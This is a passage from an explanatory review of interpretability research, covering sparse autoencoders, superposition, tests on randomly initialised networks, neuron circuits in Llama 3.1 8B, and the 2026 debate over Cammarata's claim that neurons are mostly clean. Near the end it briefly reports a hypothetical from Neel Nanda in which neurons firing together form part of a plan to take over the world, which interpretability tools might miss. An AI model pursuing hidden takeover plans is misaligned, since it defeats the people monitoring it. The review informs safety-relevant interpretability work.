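The penalty also shrinks activations and sets weak ones to zero. Suppose *x* − *b* is exactly one column multiplied by a strength *s*. The best activation for that column minimizes (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and anything weaker than 0.1 becomes zero. In the absolute-value toy networks, polysemanticity often appeared only among weak activations, so an extracted feature may look cleaner than the network's use of that direction. Many newer autoencoders use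 a variant called TopK, which avoids this shrinkage by keeping only the *k* largest activations instead of penalizing all of them.

### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. This model is an intermediate case between the toy autoencoders and a large language model. It learned from real text, so nobody knew its features in advance, but it was small enough for the researchers to train many autoencoders on its activations. These autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 directions and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors. The researchers concentrated on one with 4,096 directions.

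One neuron in the transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The extracted features were much easier to describe, and the researchers argued that several of them had specific effects on the output and didn't correspond to any neuron. Because there were far more features than neurons, they described this as extracting features from superposition.

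They avoided some stronger algorithms partly because these might recover features that the transformer itself couldn't read. A sparse autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the network is. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) worked on the same approach in parallel. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they call superposition a "hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity.

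The researchers set the number of directions, and an autoencoder can learn more directions than a layer has dimensions even when the layer has no superposition. Suppose two neurons represent one feature each, and both features are sometimes present at strength 1. The activation vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two directions along the axes can reconstruct all three, with a penalty of 2λ for (1, 1). A third direction along the diagonal lowers that penalty to 1.41λ, so training favors adding it if the autoencoder is large enough. The autoencoder then has three directions in two dimensions, and a person could easily describe the third as "both present", although both neurons are monosemantic.

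Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description. But they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features exist beyond any single model.

### The same method on random networks

Weights that have never been trained are a useful control because they can't contain anything learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

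| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | trained | random |
| Fully randomized | random | random |
| Before training | starting values | starting values |
| Noise control | new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

In the two randomized versions, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. Most of the autoencoders were TopK, with 64 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions and 32 active at a time.

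The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them automatically. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. It then received texts with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the right words were marked. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

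For Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The reconstruction measures were also far closer between the trained and random networks than between either of them and the noise control. In the smallest model, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed as the models grew.

The fully randomized network does well without trained weights, and the noise control fails even with them. These scores therefore depend more on each token always entering the network as the same vector than on whether the network has learned anything.

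### Two explanations for the random result

One explanation is that text is already sparse and random weights preserve this sparsity. If a layer's input is *x* = *Az*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and the columns of *A* are their directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WA*)*z*. The sparse features *z* are unchanged, but their directions are now the columns of *WA*.

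The token vectors of a transformer with random weights meet the definition of superposition, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. An autoencoder that recovers these tokens has found real features in superposition, but the transformer didn't learn them through training.

The other explanation is that random networks make their input sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer ReLU network. They did the same with Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread. They then measured how sparse an autoencoder could be at a given accuracy.

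Before passing through the random network, the data with features allowed much sparser reconstructions than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was small, which suggests that a random network's output looks fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. The experiments support both explanations, and the researchers leave open which matters more in random transformers.

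Interpretable features are therefore not enough to show that training created superposition, since both explanations predict them without any training. Similar features in separately trained models are not enough either, because any two networks run on the same text receive the same tokens.

A better test is to look for features that only the trained network has. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth. One fired on "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its automatic description was nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. One fired on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues accordingly claim only that average scores fail to show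 learned features, not that autoencoders find none.

Their result doesn't overturn the one from 2023. They note that the automatic scores of Bricken and colleagues did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. That study used MLP neurons, whereas the residual stream carries the token vectors forward directly, so single-token features survive more easily there. But a difference between trained and random networks shows only that training made features more interpretable, which could happen without superposition.

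### Random parts in the autoencoder

The autoencoder also needs a control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. In others, either the encoder's or the decoder's directions stayed fixed.

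On activations from the model Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 on automatic interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. A cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so the version with partly fixed directions could learn quite a lot, which makes the fully fixed versions the stricter test.

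The researchers also tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder had the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none (one found 3), although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the data.

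When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when it has learned the wrong directions, and in a language model nobody could detect this from the reconstruction alone.

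### A circuit made of neurons

If an extracted set of features is unreliable, one alternative is to study the neurons directly. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B and found the small circuit for subject-verb agreement described earlier. Their benchmark consists of pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For example, the next word should be "have" after "The secretaries near the cars" and "has" after "The secretary near the cars". The researchers measured how strongly the model favors the correct verb form over the other.

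To find the neurons responsible, the researchers could have changed each one in turn and rerun the model, but the model has more than 450,000 neurons. It takes less computation to estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient, which is the rate at which the result changes with that activation. In a nonlinear network, the gradient can change between the two activation values. The researchers therefore used the usual solution, integrated gradients, and averaged the gradient over ten points.

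Their own method, RelP, needs only one pass. It freezes the attention weights, the normalization and part of the activation function at their values for the current sentence, which leaves a nearly linear network. The remaining nonlinearity is in the neurons, each of which multiplies two numbers. If these are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but crediting each number with its value times its gradient gives 6 + 6 = 12. RelP halves each credit so that the total is 6.

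Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs and tested a circuit of the top-ranked ones on 40 others. They fixed all neurons outside the circuit at their average activations and checked that the model's preference remained. Then they fixed the circuit's neurons instead and checked that the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two different words as two, passed both tests almost perfectly.

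The circuits made of autoencoder features were not much smaller than the circuits made of neurons, although the autoencoders had eight times as many directions as the layers they described. They should have been much smaller if autoencoder directions were the network's real units and neurons were only mixtures of them. This may mean that the autoencoders found the wrong units. But verb agreement is also a favorable case for neurons, because grammatical number matters in almost every sentence, and in the toy models, frequent and important features were the most likely to have their own neurons.

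### Small circuits of polysemantic neurons

In the sparsest five-neuron networks of Elhage and colleagues, the circuit for any one feature would have only two neurons, but each is involved in four features. The agreement benchmark could hide this kind of polysemanticity because it varies whether the subject is singular or plural and little else. Similarly, neuron 4e:55 would seem to respond only to cats in a test that contained only cats.

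A small circuit rules out the possibility that the network spreads this behavior too thinly across its neurons for any small group to account for it.

Arora and colleagues describe one neuron in the circuits that fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another has negative activations for plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive ones for what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Unlike the activations of ReLU neurons, these can be negative because each is the product of two numbers. Two features could therefore share a neuron with opposite signs, as in the networks of Lecomte and colleagues. The circuit doesn't show whether the features came to share the neuron by chance.

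In a second experiment, the researchers asked an instruction-trained version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A neuron whose description mentions state capitals strongly affected the answers. By rescaling it, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. A single neuron can therefore play a clear role in a task, whatever else it responds to in other texts.

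### Letting people compare neurons and directions

People can look at the images that activate a unit in an image model and judge whether they have something in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 participants to compare neurons to extracted directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They note that a similar comparison by Bricken and colleagues covered only 162 units and used a single rater.

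In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did. They then had to pick which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 80 neurons from each model and one extracted direction for each neuron.

The first experiment had a confounder. If the activating images all showed fish and the others showed dogs, participants could choose the fish without recognizing any pattern within the images. For the second and third experiments, the researchers drew the contrasting images from the same or related categories. Accuracy was as follows, with margins of about 1.5 percentage points:

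| Experiment | Neurons | Extracted directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If people either recognize the pattern or guess, 76.2% correct means they recognized it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% means about 70%. The extracted directions are clearly easier to recognize, but many neurons are recognizable too. This is compatible with the small neuron circuits in Llama, because participants judged what activates a unit, while the circuits depend on how a unit affects the output.

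The way the researchers chose the directions probably accounts for part of the advantage. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates activations as sums of directions with no negative components, rather than sparse autoencoders. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factored the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, this procedure will tend to pick one or the other, so the participants see more uniform images. This is a fair way to show that neurons mix patterns, but grouping similar images could also help somewhat in an untrained network. Repeating the trials on a randomly initialized ResNet50 would measure how much it helps there.

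Participants recognized the extracted directions more easily in deeper layers, with correlations with depth of 0.35 and 0.38 in the two models. For neurons, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. Deeper neurons may mix more patterns, or deeper patterns may be easier for people to recognize once separated.

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each direction lines up with a single neuron, on a scale from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all neurons to 1 for a direction along one neuron. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45, and they interpret the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. But a layer with two features at 45 degrees to its two neurons could score 0 without superposition. And because they extracted only ten directions at a time from layers with at least 64 neurons, the experiment can't show that either network has more features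 than neurons.

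## Re-examining single neurons in trained image and language models

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that the things that share a neuron are mostly related, and that researchers, himself included, misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons because they didn't see the connection.

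Toy models of polysemanticity assume that the features sharing a neuron are unrelated. If Cammarata is right, these models explain something rare in trained networks.

### From cats and cars to a V shape

Cammarata was one of the researchers who described neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 in 2020 as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs. For the new essay, he reopened the same grid of images and asked what one thing they might all show. In a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he recalls that the answer was obvious almost at once: the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

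News reports on the essay give more examples. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. The International Business Times adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

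Some of these images are much better evidence than others. A fox looks a lot like a cat, and a bullet train looks a bit like a car, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars might respond to foxes and bullet trains anyway.

| Image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it mixes cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped flame | fires | silent |
| Corner of a pool table | fires | silent |
| Fox face | fires | may fire |
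| Nose of a bullet train | fires | may fire |
| Dobermann, snail's shell | silent | silent |
| Round-faced cat | silent | fires |
| Van with a flat front | silent | fires |

The flame and the pool table favor the new interpretation, that the neuron responds to a V shape. The round-faced cat and the van, which the news reports don't mention, would test whether the neuron responds less to cats and vehicles without that shape. The interpretation also has to explain the response to cat legs in the 2020 description.

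HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This is a weaker claim than calling it a V detector. A pure V detector would respond as strongly to a V drawn on paper as to a cat. If the neuron responds more strongly to cats and cars than to other V shapes, the shape may explain why one neuron detects both without fully describing what the neuron does.

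Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had found a clean car detector whose output went mainly to neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing cars on dog neurons to save space. But if those neurons instead detect a pose that cars and dogs share, a car detector is a sensible input for them.

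*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) keeps to the older explanation, attributing polysemantic neurons in the same network to superposition, and uses sparse autoencoders to split some of them into cleaner parts. That paper studied early layers, so it doesn't directly contradict the new reading of a late neuron. A successful split wouldn't refute that reading either, because an autoencoder could also divide a real V detector into separate directions for pointed cats and pointed cars.

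### Related meanings that grow apart

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing begins to respond to something similar, and then to something similar to that. His main example is a neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". Each step is small, because "diy" contains "iy" and means the same as "do it yourself". But the two ends of the chain are alike in neither spelling nor meaning, so anyone who saw only those would call the neuron polysemantic.

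A long enough chain of small steps could connect almost any two things, so the idea needs tests that could show it is wrong. One test is whether the links in the middle still activate the neuron. If "iy" and "do it yourself" did but "diy" didn't, the chain would be a story made up afterward. Another test is whether each new meaning appeared after the one it grew from, which researchers can check in the copies of a network they often save during training. The chance mechanism of Lecomte and colleagues instead predicts that a neuron has weights for both features from the start.

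The inputs in other odd mixtures share a hidden property. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly fired on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as ordinary letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" in both.

A network could plausibly learn at least the Base64 part of this. Base64 encodes three characters at a time, turning "pro" into "cHJv" and "pre" into "cHJl". Any lower-case word that starts with "pr" at the beginning of a group of three therefore starts with "cHJ" in Base64. Hardly anyone reading a list of activating texts would notice this connection, though it is present in the data.

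### Five reasons a neuron can look polysemantic

According to Cammarata, polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer more than about the neuron. He lists five possible reasons for it:

- Bad tools: the method for inspecting the neuron isn't good enough.
- Bad explanations: researchers drew the wrong conclusions from those tools.
- Bad learning: the network learned poorly because of its architecture, its training data or something else.
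- Recursive generalization: the neuron branched off in a few related directions.
- Superposition: the network packed unrelated things into the same neurons because they rarely collide.

Bad tools and bad explanations make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. Bad learning could include networks that get stuck with mixed neurons even though clean ones would work just as well, as in the decoders of Jermyn and colleagues. It might also include collisions at initialization, which the list doesn't mention.

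Cammarata describes superposition more narrowly than the usual definition, which doesn't require the features to be unrelated. In the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text, related words shared directions because there was too little room for all of them. Cammarata would presumably call a real layer like that a case of generalization, while Elhage and colleagues would call it superposition. Part of the dispute is therefore about words, and the rest is about whether a network that runs short of neurons combines features arbitrarily or by similarity.

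### A cleaner last layer

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata says that architectural problems made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look worse. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn better. He reports that with these improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable.

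This may be stronger evidence than the new reading of 4e:55, because it comes from an intervention. If the last layer was incoherent because the model had too few neurons for the features in its data, an architecture of the same size should have had the same problem.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the comparison isolates the effect of the architecture only if the same people judged both networks with the same tools and by the same standard. If they inspected the old network with the tools of 2020 and the new one with those of 2026, some of the difference comes from the tools. Second, "overflow" may itself describe a shortage of neurons. If a badly designed network leaves its last layers to do work that earlier layers should have done, the last layers can run out of neurons even though the network as a whole has enough. A better architecture would then relieve a local shortage,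 and superposition could still have been the immediate cause of the polysemanticity.

### Two audits of language models

Cammarata also examined two language models. One of them, GPT-2 XL, is an early model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that he managed to interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, and that he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

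The network can't be the cause either, because GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023. Only the tools, the people using them and the definition of success could have changed.

The 1.7% from 2023 are the 5,203 neurons for which a short description by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance in activation. In 2026, Cammarata used newer AI tools to test whether a neuron had one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning even if its description falls short of the 2023 threshold. For example, the description may correctly identify what makes the neuron fire strongly but leave out many weaker responses, or fail to predict how strong each response will be.

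The other model is Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the unit of measurement is also different. The preliminary audit counted poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. HeadTopics notes that these figures depend on the choice of thresholds.

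| Audit | What it counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all neurons | a short description captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, small related offshoots allowed | about 90% |

Judging a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can hide polysemanticity. Suppose a neuron has positive activations for French text and negative ones for baseball. Each pole responds to one thing, so both count as monosemantic, although the neuron responds to two unrelated things. In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, every polysemantic neuron had one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so an audit by poles would have found no polysemanticity.

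Counting each pole separately is reasonable because later layers can distinguish the two poles by their sign. But it makes the 90% for Qwen3-32B hard to compare with the 70% for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons have almost no negative pole (their activation function never goes below about −0.17). If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have two clean poles. Even in those neurons, the two poles may be unrelated.

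thezvi, who considers the essay good and important work, also warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% wasn't a like-for-like improvement. The fairest of the three comparisons is between the two audits of GPT-2 XL, and even that one mixes better tools with a different standard. Applying the 2023 score to the 2026 descriptions of the same 500 neurons would separate the two.

### The follow-up in November

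The essay promised a companion paper with more detail on larger models, such as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. On 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They ablate a neuron, switching it off and recording what changes, to work out where its activation matters. They then describe its function in a sentence and test whether the description predicts when the neuron fires. They report 95% accuracy.

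One of the neurons fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Its description also covers its output, which goes to later neurons related to social class and wealth. A description this specific is easier to refute than a general theme because it implies, for example, that the neuron should not fire on "1% milk".

Whether 95% accuracy is impressive depends on what share of the test cases are firings. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a thousand. Always predicting silence is then right 99.9% of the time. If predictions based on a description are correct for 95% of the firing tokens and 95% of the silent ones, a million tokens would produce 950 correct predictions of firing and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the predicted firings would be real. But if half the test cases are firings, guessing gives 50%, and 95% is a very good result.

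Weak activations also matter, because a test that uses only cases where a neuron activates strongly or not at all would give a perfect score to many neurons in the absolute-value toy networks, even though they also respond more weakly to secondary features.

### Is the standard too loose?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised the most direct objection. According to the International Business Times, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

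Under the audit's standard, the "diy" neuron could count as having one main function with offshoots. Under a stricter standard, it detects two different things, a pair of letters and a phrase about home improvement. The audits don't report how many neurons would pass if offshoots weren't allowed.

Descriptions can also become so elaborate that they would cover nearly anything. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. That may be exactly what the neuron detects, but a longer description can more easily join two unrelated things. As a partial safeguard, Cammarata asks how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. This rules out "cats or cars", but not every far-fetched theme.

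His essay also answers the objection about offshoots. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as having a few grouped meanings, because the network probably treats them as similar. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He now thinks of neurons less as names for objects and more as control flow, and would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

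That is a reasonable way to study a network, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda. Anyone monitoring a model needs to know which of the grouped meanings is active, and the neuron alone may not show that. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a related worry: understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

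Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* (2026) also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who puts the share of what happens inside leading models that anyone understands at under 0.01%. His figure and Cammarata's 90% aren't necessarily in conflict, because naming what activates a neuron is a small part of explaining what billions of weights compute. Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons as small as circuits of autoencoder features, which suggests that neurons are a workable place to start on that larger task.

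The most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI was holding talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership in the months around publication. Neither the praise nor the talks are evidence about neurons, and the essay had not been peer reviewed.

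### What a list of features leaves out

Experiments on the synthetic autoencoder can't show whether the meanings on a real neuron are unrelated, because the autoencoder's features are just positions in a list. Feature 3 has no shape or meaning that it could share with feature 17, so when both end up on one neuron, there is no common theme for researchers to overlook. Whether InceptionV1 also combined unrelated things depends on whether the things its neurons respond to, such as cats and cars, have something in common.

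The list also fixes what counts as a feature, which can determine whether a layer appears to be in superposition. Suppose a layer has six neurons, three for shapes (pointed, round, square) and three for surfaces (furry, shiny, wooden). Together they can represent nine kinds of object. A cat's face is pointed and furry, for example, and the front of a car is pointed and shiny. Someone who treats the objects as features will count nine features in six dimensions, find that every neuron responds to three of them, and diagnose superposition. But the same weights give six features and six monosemantic neurons if the shapes and surfaces are the features.

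The two descriptions make different predictions about new objects. A neuron that detects pointed shapes should respond to a pointed wooden object the first time it is shown one, but there is no reason to expect this if training merely assigned cats and cars to the same neuron. The pool table is therefore better evidence than more cats would be.

Finding a theme after the fact is weak evidence against superposition, because themes are easy to find. Suppose 200 simple properties, such as "pointed", "shiny" or "symmetrical", each fit 30% of all objects. You can then expect about five of them to fit any three unrelated objects by chance (200 × 0.3³ = 5.4).

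Testing new images quickly rules out such accidents. The chance that any of the 200 properties correctly sorts ten objects that activate the neuron and ten that don't is about 1 in 30,000. But this estimate holds only if the properties are independent of what the neuron detects and the researcher doesn't adjust the theme along the way. The flames and pool tables are therefore much stronger evidence if Cammarata predicted the neuron's response before he measured it.

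Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that shows both the appeal and the danger of this kind of reasoning. The neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, a seemingly unrelated set of things that Italy produces. Testing it on Japanese sports cars and Italian shoes would help show whether the connection to Italy is a discovery or a coincidence.

### A blind test with made-up neurons

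Researchers could test whether themes like the V shape are real by comparing real neurons with made-up ones that respond to two unrelated things. To make one, they would take two neurons that each clearly detect one thing, such as dog heads and brick walls, and combine the images that activate each most strongly into one grid. One person would see grids from both real and made-up neurons, without knowing which is which, and write a single theme for each grid. A second person, who sees only the theme, would then predict which new images activate the neuron.

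If the themes for made-up neurons predicted new images as well as the themes for real ones, finding a theme would be little evidence that a neuron's meanings are related. If the themes for real neurons predicted much better, the meanings of those neurons would have to be related in some way that the made-up ones lack. The new images should come from outside the groups already in the grid, so that the second person can't score well just by looking for more dogs. They should also include images that activate the neuron weakly and moderately as well as strongly.

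Two studies have run parts of this test, though neither included made-up mixtures. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons and extracted features without knowing which were which, and the person rated the features much higher. In the image-matching trials of Colin and colleagues, participants seem to have recognized the pattern only about half the time for neurons in ResNet50, an architecture that already included a major improvement for training deep layers. This fits poorly with a network that is clean throughout. But the participants saw just nine activating images per unit and had no practice in looking for poses, so they may have missed themes that Cammarata would have found.

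Even a theme that passes such a test would not explain why its members share a neuron. Cammarata reports that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. We would also expect this if a shortage of neurons caused the sharing, because a bigger model has less need to group things.

Widening InceptionV1 and retraining it several times on the same images would be more informative. If V-shaped cats and V-shaped cars moved to separate neurons and no neuron still responded to pool tables, the old grouping was probably a way to save neurons, even though it was based on a visual similarity. If a neuron for V shapes remained at every width, the shape itself would seem to be useful to the network.
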